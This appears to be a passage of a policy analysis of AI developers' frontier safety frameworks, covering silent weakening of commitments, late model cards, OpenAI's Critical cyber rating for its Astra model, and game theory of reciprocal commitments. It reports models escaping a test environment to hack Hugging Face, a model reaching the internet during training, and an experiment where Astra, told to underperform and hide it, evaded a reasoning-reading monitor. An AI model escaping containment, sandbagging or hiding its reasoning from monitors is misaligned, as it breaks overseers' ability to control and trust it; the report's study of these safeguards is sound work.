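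xAI's thresholds changed at a similarly convenient time. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI could say that it had never adopted the draft.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account of a revision alone that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 significant changes. The accounts didn't mention 30% of these and described another 34% too generally for a reader to identify them. For example, Google DeepMind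 announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a number, "e.g. 2x", from its threshold for faster AI research. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

Across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding document. The revisions also added new commitments, and if these count as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to about 48%. Someone relying on the developers' accounts of the changes would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

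AI models did much of the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person checked the work independently. Using different coders changed the totals by a few percentage points but didn't reverse the findings. Zhu draws no conclusion about the developers' motives.

### Short tests and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual system card, saying it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, but didn't publish the model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand.

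OpenAI's explanation has some basis in the commitments seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any already released. But a model that is ordinary overall can still be unusually good at something dangerous, and outsiders can't check this without a report. Google's explanation is weaker, because an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one once the public can use it.

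In February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked where they were. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

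In all three cases, the company avoided or delayed a report by choosing how to classify the release. A simpler rule would require a report on the day anyone outside the company gets access. xAI had less of an excuse with Grok 4, which it released without a model card even though its draft framework had promised to share test results.

Developers can also publish on time but test less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may well be true of tests a computer can run and score, but testers also need time to discover what a model can do when someone pushes it hard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes simulated cyberattacks in which AI agents did up to 59% better when testers let them process ten times as much text, with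 no sign of a limit. A developer that cuts its tests short will therefore tend to underestimate how dangerous its model is.

### Promises left unfulfilled

Some promises lapse. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. It put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having published a definition of ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson, asked about this by a journalist, called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

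Anthropic had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4 protections and had tested Claude Opus 4 for them, but it hadn't said what those protections would be. The original promise was useful because it would have made Anthropic plan for the next danger before meeting it. The revision removed that deadline without drawing attention to the change.

Companies have also done poorly at keeping the joint promise they made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six signatories that hadn't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Zhu counted twelve companies with frameworks in September 2026, no more than in December 2025. xAI published its final version six months after the deadline.

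The 2023 White House commitments have been checked the most systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

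The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, and any constructive step could earn a point even if the company also took another that worked against it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether companies had changed their behavior because of the commitments or were already doing what they promised.

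### Thresholds that outsiders can't compare

A developer under pressure can defend a weak safeguard by saying that it is doing as much as its rivals. This claim is harder for outsiders to check because developers don't all define their thresholds in the same way. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Both companies could then truthfully say that they had followed their frameworks, even though only OpenAI would have had to act.

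The paper illustrates the problem with two models from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview was the more capable attacker, but it triggered no cybersecurity threshold because Anthropic's policy did not have one at the time.

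Someone who read only the two policies would have expected OpenAI to be the more cautious company, but Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos anyway. This makes the case a poor example of a company doing less than its rival, though it shows how little readers can learn from the policies.

Access restrictions are a clearer case of false parity. The paper estimates that a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime if anyone could use it through a public service. Suppose two developers with such a model both announce "trusted access" for approved customers only. One checks identities strictly and monitors use well, which reduces the expected harm to 1% of that figure, or $680 million a year. The other approves customers carelessly and reduces it to only 10%, or $6.8 billion. Both can claim the same safeguard, although the second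 leaves ten times as much expected harm.

The paper's estimates are rough, and it describes its figures for the effect of access restrictions as assumptions, but the tenfold difference doesn't depend on them. To detect that difference, an auditor would need to know how often criminals pass the identity checks and how often users get around the model's refusals, and companies rarely publish these numbers.

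The paper proposes common minimum thresholds, which a company could exceed but not go below.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None in April 2026 | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important weaknesses | Completes the 32-step simulated attack at least sometimes, with a fixed computing budget |
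| Biological weapons (lower level) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | None yet |
| Automated AI research | Progress doubles in speed, judged over a year | Progress speeds up substantially | Progress is five times as fast as in 2024, for several months | Progress is five times as fast as the earlier trend, for at least three months |

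The threshold for AI research is the easiest to apply because it uses a published index of scores on many tests. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before it announced Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of the threshold of five times.

Under the proposed minimum for cyberattacks, the result can depend on how many times the model attempts the attack. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing fifty times in a row. A developer that chose the number of attempts could therefore strongly influence the result. To prevent this, the paper proposes fixing the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance.

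The companies' wording on biological weapons is already similar, but the paper found no test good enough to base a minimum on. Existing tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of the process of making a weapon, or belong to one company and can't be repeated by others.

### How much of this competition caused

The most direct evidence comes from people inside the companies. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" while competitors kept building. Gallagher, who quotes this, adds that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky was also defending the decision to drop the pause, which gave him a reason to blame Anthropic's rivals rather than the company itself. The people who described OpenAI's shorter tests to the Financial Times also blamed competition. They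 were anonymous, but they are more persuasive on this point because they were contradicting their own company's account.

The timing of a change is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it looks. If six developers each release a major model every three months, there is about a 60% chance that any given day falls within a week of a release, so a revision or missing report will often look like a response to a rival even when it isn't. Anthropic's security change in May 2025 clearly fits the schedule of its own Claude Opus 4 launch. Public information doesn't settle whether Anthropic would have delayed that launch if no rival had been close, which we would need to know to link the change to competition.

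The companies in the closest race have scored better than others on safety commitments. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the best frameworks in SaferAI's grading. These results don't rule out competition as the main reason for weak commitments, because these companies also have more staff and face more scrutiny, and most of what the two studies measured, such as publishing reports, slows a company down much less than withholding a model.

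Immature testing explains much of the weakening, especially the vague wording. Nobody knows how to measure some of these abilities well, so a company that wrote a precise threshold could easily get it wrong. This is a fair defense of OpenAI's difficulty in testing for long-range autonomy, but it hardly justifies a missing report, since a company can publish the results it has and explain how uncertain they are.

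Honest learning probably accounts for some of the revisions too. Developers wrote their first frameworks with almost no experience, and if they promised things that turned out to be useless or impossible, most corrections would weaken the text. But Zhu found that companies were quieter about the commitments they loosened than about those they tightened, and learning gives them no obvious reason to be. Carelessness doesn't explain that pattern well either, because careless staff should forget to mention both kinds of change about equally often. It better explains late documents and forgotten deadlines.

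The evidence that competition was a cause is strongest for hurried testing and weakest for vague wording, which many frameworks had from the start. Competition probably contributed to late reports and last-minute revisions through the launch date. A developer that expects a delay to be expensive will set the date first, then postpone or relax whatever isn't ready, such as a model card or part of a security standard.

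Some safeguards survive this kind of pressure. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while competing hard with one another, all strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said its new filters only moderately increased the compute needed to run the model, and none of the three companies had to let a rival get ahead.

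## OpenAI's Astra model and its highest risk threshold

None of the developers that added protections in 2025 had to stop work to do so. In August 2026, however, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had promised to halt development at that level until it had worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and released the model 27 days later. It also paused other work that summer and autumn for other reasons, and its announcements tend not to distinguish between these pauses. Outsiders have to separate them to judge whether the threshold changed what OpenAI did.

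### What counts as Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said this threshold sounded extremely high.

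A Critical model could be dangerous even if it is never released, because someone could steal it or it could attack other computers on its own during a test. OpenAI therefore requires its development safeguards to be in place as soon as it forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level.

Models below the Critical level were also dangerous during testing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, but not Astra. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

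### What OpenAI stopped, and when

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let the jobs resume one at a time as it made them safer.

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra except where it already met new, stricter security requirements.

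On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and on September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

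| What OpenAI stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | From the July incident, resuming one at a time | Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by August 18 | Hugging Face incident |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | From August 7, with many jobs still paused on August 18 | Possible Critical rating |
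| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for later versions of Astra | Until August 28 | Both |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Another model reaching the internet |

The threshold probably didn't cause the two-week pause, which got the most attention. OpenAI had already moved on to smaller-scale training by August 18, so a full two-week pause must have begun by August 4, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident. In the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

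The dates fit a response to an accident better than a response to a risk threshold. OpenAI, however, told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it presented the two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development".

### A response written after the crossing

In the almost 16 months after publishing its framework, OpenAI didn't publish a standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. When OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document in May on complying with Californian and European law, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

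OpenAI then announced the possible crossing and its new security requirements in the same post. Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were that standard, so only work that fell short of them had to stop. It could also say that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating. Neither argument is absurd, but if OpenAI can end a halt by writing a standard, a halt could in principle last only one night.

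In its September post, OpenAI required the safeguards to "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for advanced attacks, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not specify what result would meet either requirement. In the same post, it confirmed the Critical rating and declared its safeguards good enough for release.

A developer that writes the rule at this point already has a nearly finished model and knows how each requirement would affect its release. If OpenAI had promised in 2025 to give outside testers 60 days with any Critical model before releasing it, and those 60 days had begun on August 7, Astra couldn't have been released before October 6. A release on September 3 would have been an obvious breach. Without such a rule, OpenAI could choose the length of the delay, and outsiders had nothing to compare it with.

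In OpenAI's defense, a security standard written in April 2025 would have missed what the company learned in July 2026 and might have required the wrong protections. But a minimum testing period or an independent check would have depended much less on such details.

The threshold still committed OpenAI to deciding whether Astra was Critical, protecting the model before release, and making a case to its Safety Advisory Group that the protections were sufficient. These commitments are closer to a duty to review the model seriously than to a promise to stop.

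### What compliance cost

The threshold delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, the time between the first warning and the launch. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout.

The delay to the large training run may have mattered more to OpenAI's competitive position, since the run was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI held the run for at least ten days, from August 18 to August 28, or for three weeks if the hold began with the Astra announcement. OpenAI wrote that its overall security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total.

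Monitoring uses computing power continually. OpenAI estimated that its new system uses about 20% as much as the monitored models use to generate output. Some press reports implied that it uses a fifth of all the company's computing power, which is too high. On the same hardware, a 30-day training run would take 36 days if all its computing went to generating monitored output, or 33 days if half did.

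Most of this cost would also exist without the Critical threshold, because OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI also had to monitor every other internal use of it with tools. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI then extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra, and a spokesperson said the company would not directly pass on the cost of safety monitoring.

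OpenAI also restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when asked to build working demonstrations of attacks, Astra completed 92% of the tasks with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed only 5% without special access, so ordinary customers lost little that they'd had before, though OpenAI gave up the chance to sell them a new ability.

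OpenAI warned that false alarms from its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may be able to review the problem and continue, but a task that runs through another company's software stops. That could drive away the business customers who use AI agents most.

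The threshold's largest cost to OpenAI may be the money it didn't raise by going public. In an interview Fortune released on September 12, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. But OpenAI's framework did not require it to postpone a listing, and it can still list later. Companies also have many reasons to put off going public, so the delay is weak evidence of what the threshold cost.

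### What rivals did in the meantime

OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, did not join it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but that neither was stopping.

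OpenAI therefore delayed when its main rival had declined to, which makes the delay more informative than if everyone had paused. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position, however. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the tests in OpenAI's own comparisons at launch. OpenAI couldn't have been certain of that result in early August, but a company with a model this strong could probably expect to survive a delay of a few weeks.

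### Whether the threshold made the difference

OpenAI might have done nearly all of this without a framework. One of its models had just hacked another company, and OpenAI had already begun to isolate its research systems and slow its training. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, the White House was preparing a process for evaluating models before release, and lawmakers were becoming alarmed. OpenAI was also subject to new laws, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with them covers the risk that a model used inside the company might escape human oversight.

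The pause that began on September 20 supports this reading. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had got onto the internet. OpenAI didn't cite a capability threshold. Since an accident was enough to make OpenAI stop then, one could also have been enough in August.

This affects how much credit OpenAI should get under the earlier test of a kept promise, where a sacrifice counts for less if any developer would have had to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there was an 80% chance that the incident would have forced even an opportunist to act as OpenAI did. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the observer's confidence that OpenAI is resolute rises only from 50% to 54%.

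Some security specialists were unimpressed for a similar reason. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, pointed out that AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else that safeguards were needed without adding these ones themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.

But the incident doesn't fully explain OpenAI's precautions, because Astra had not taken part in it and OpenAI singled Astra out for stricter treatment the day after its finding. Besides the extra monitoring, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI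 agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI could also have argued that Astra was not Critical. The definition refers to "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI's own experts had tested the model against a browser and an operating system. Astra broke into the browser's official version after 41 hours in total and took control of the operating system within 12 hours, with the experts supervising but giving no help. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which OpenAI could have used as an excuse to keep Astra at High.

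OpenAI read its framework narrowly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. With Astra, it chose the stricter reading and acted before it was sure. That is evidence in OpenAI's favor, even though the choice was easier than it would have been in June because much of the affected work had already stopped and denying the danger so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have looked terrible.

The most likely explanation is that the accident caused most of the pause in training, while the threshold caused the extra protection for Astra and part of the delay before its release. The threshold therefore constrained OpenAI, but fairly mildly. OpenAI had to do things it probably wouldn't have done otherwise, but it didn't have to let a rival take the lead.

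### Two days from rating to release

OpenAI released its first Critical model two days after confirming the rating. Critics can fairly point to that timing, but it didn't in itself break OpenAI's promise, which required sufficient safeguards and didn't require keeping the model off the market. OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks. Whether it kept the promise depends on whether they were sufficient, which OpenAI's leadership decided on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The public has seen only a summary of the report behind that decision, partly because the full version could help attackers.

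Some of the results in the summary are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the other layers of protection. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found some new ways around them in its own searches and added protections against those.

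In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more clearly how this test related to Astra's training, and to stress that a lack of failures in tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

The results on monitoring are more worrying. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out, and Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to hide its abilities in this way.

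These were cases where OpenAI had instructed the model to deceive. In the test based on the Hugging Face incident, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack OpenAI had told Astra to make. But monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and for some requests it can send an alert but can't automatically stop the model.

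The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no overall judgment about whether monitoring would work, but OpenAI still released the model.

That is probably the best evidence that the release schedule still mattered. A few more weeks might have been enough to answer a question about one of the main safeguards for OpenAI's first Critical model. The framework didn't require OpenAI to wait for the answer, because it lets the company judge for itself when it has enough evidence.

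### The September pause and the November rules

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

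The safeguards OpenAI had added over the summer seem to have helped. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI kept launching products during the pause. On September 22 it introduced two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it published a safety account of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A halt in training delays future models, but a company can keep earning money from the ones it has. Outsiders who hear that a developer has "paused" therefore need to know whether it has stopped training models, launching products, or both.

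In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI described rules that depend less on a model reaching a particular threshold. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests its containment by having its strongest models continually try to break out. A model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

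A system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it blocks all requests to the models if it breaks down. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

These rules come closer to following Schelling's advice to divide a commitment into small steps, because OpenAI has to apply them all the time. But outsiders will see few of these decisions, which limits how much the rules can add to OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI also wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often that happens.

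### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework. It was therefore rewriting its rules just as a model reached their highest risk level, much as Anthropic had changed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's changes so far seem to go in a different direction from Anthropic's, because most of them add requirements. But OpenAI announced them in a series of blog posts that don't make clear which are firm commitments and which describe current practice.

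The April 2025 framework still appears to be the latest published version, so the competitor clause formally remains in effect. OpenAI didn't announce that it was using the clause for Astra, although it could have tried to. Nick Mo, the head of Ridge Security, argued in August that criminals already had openly available models with similar abilities and no safeguards. If OpenAI had been able to confirm this, it could have cited those models as a reason to apply weaker safeguards to Astra. Whether OpenAI keeps the clause in the new framework will be better evidence of its intentions than its silence about the clause in a month when being careful put it at little disadvantage.

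The rewritten framework will also show whether OpenAI has learned to decide how it will respond to a threshold before a model crosses it. The published version still has no Critical standard for biological weapons or AI self-improvement. OpenAI has begun to prepare for the biological threshold by drawing up four scenarios, holding a two-day workshop with 25 outside experts, and listing possible safeguards. If it publishes a standard while its models are still below that threshold, outsiders will be able to check the next release against a rule written before OpenAI knew what it would have to give up to follow it.

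## Promises that depend on rivals making them too

When OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026, it didn't know whether its competitors were being as careful. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing this. It called for shared standards so that a cautious developer would not fall behind.

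A developer under competitive pressure can make a reciprocal commitment, a promise that holds only if its rivals make and keep a similar one. This is less demanding than a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever rivals do. Whether it works depends partly on what the developer would do if it were certain that its rivals were keeping their promises.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers have promised to respect the same safety threshold. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that developer gets 5 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, yet both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. Proof that the rival is keeping its promise doesn't help, because that is when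 a developer gains most by breaking its own.

Now suppose that customers and regulators would punish a developer that broke its promise alone, so that a lone breach is worth only 2. The other payoffs stay the same. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to keep its promise if the other will and to break it if the other won't. With these numbers, a developer keeps its promise if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too.

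In the high-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. This is an assurance game, in which developers mainly need to convince each other that they will stop, and inspections or shared information could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer prefers to continue whatever its rival does, they also need some way to make a breach unprofitable. But a developer can't see its rival's payoffs, and a rival can say it would stop if everyone else did whether or not that is true.

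### Why the time it takes to catch a breach matters

Even a prisoner's dilemma leaves room for cooperation if the developers face the same choice again with each new model. Suppose each promises to keep to the threshold until it learns that the other has broken it, and after that to ignore the threshold for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the promise earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping it pays when

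3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which is true if δ is at least 0.5.

A unilateral commitment would fail here. If one developer kept to the threshold whatever its rival did, the rival could break its own promise and earn 5 in every round while the first developer got 0. Few observers would expect a company to accept that. With a reciprocal commitment, the first developer gets 0 only until it discovers the breach. Its threat to retaliate is also believable, because retaliating would earn it 1 instead of 0.

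Permanent retaliation is drastic, since two companies that ignore a safety threshold endanger everyone else, but a shorter punishment can also work. If both companies drop the threshold for two rounds after a breach and then return to it, a company does better by keeping its promise when δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62.

The calculation so far assumes that the victim discovers a breach after one round. If the breach stays hidden for three rounds, the cheater gets a payoff of 5 in each of them before cooperation ends. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile only if δ³ is at least 0.5, which raises the required discount factor δ to about 0.79.

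| Rounds before rivals discover a breach | Lowest discount factor at which the promise holds | Highest tolerable chance, per round, that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

The last column assumes that developers discount the future only because there may be no next round. A developer that sees a 30% chance of the race ending with each new model has a discount factor of 0.7. With the same intentions, it would keep its promise if its rival could discover a breach after one round but not if discovery took three, so verification matters as much as goodwill.

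AI that speeds up AI research makes both problems worse. Developers have more reason to think the race will soon be decided, and a company can gain from a powerful model by using it in its own research, where rivals can't see it. Verification must also avoid false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance that one developer wrongly accuses the other, cooperation will last only about 20 rounds on average, even if neither cheats.

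### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter stating that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

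The letter asked for the ability to slow AI progress later, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

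John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at the developer Thinking Machines, said that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, where a developer willing to coordinate may hold back because it doubts that others are willing. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

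Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI was accelerating its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly controlled models could do. He proposed three steps.

First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such limits could restrict the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

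Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

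The one step that Anthropic took alone, admitting evaluators into the company, didn't require it to slow down. It was still a sensible place to start, because evaluators on the inside could uncover a breach sooner. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers the step credible because Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and some freedom to manage, whereas the other two are demands that would also bind its competitors. A developer that intends to keep its promises also has less to fear from inspectors than one that doesn't. But if only Anthropic admits them, its rivals learn how careful it is without Anthropic learning anything about them.

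Amodei also set a limit on slowing down, which works like a competitor clause for a whole country. He wrote that if developers in democracies slowed down by more than American companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

### Endorsements and a challenge

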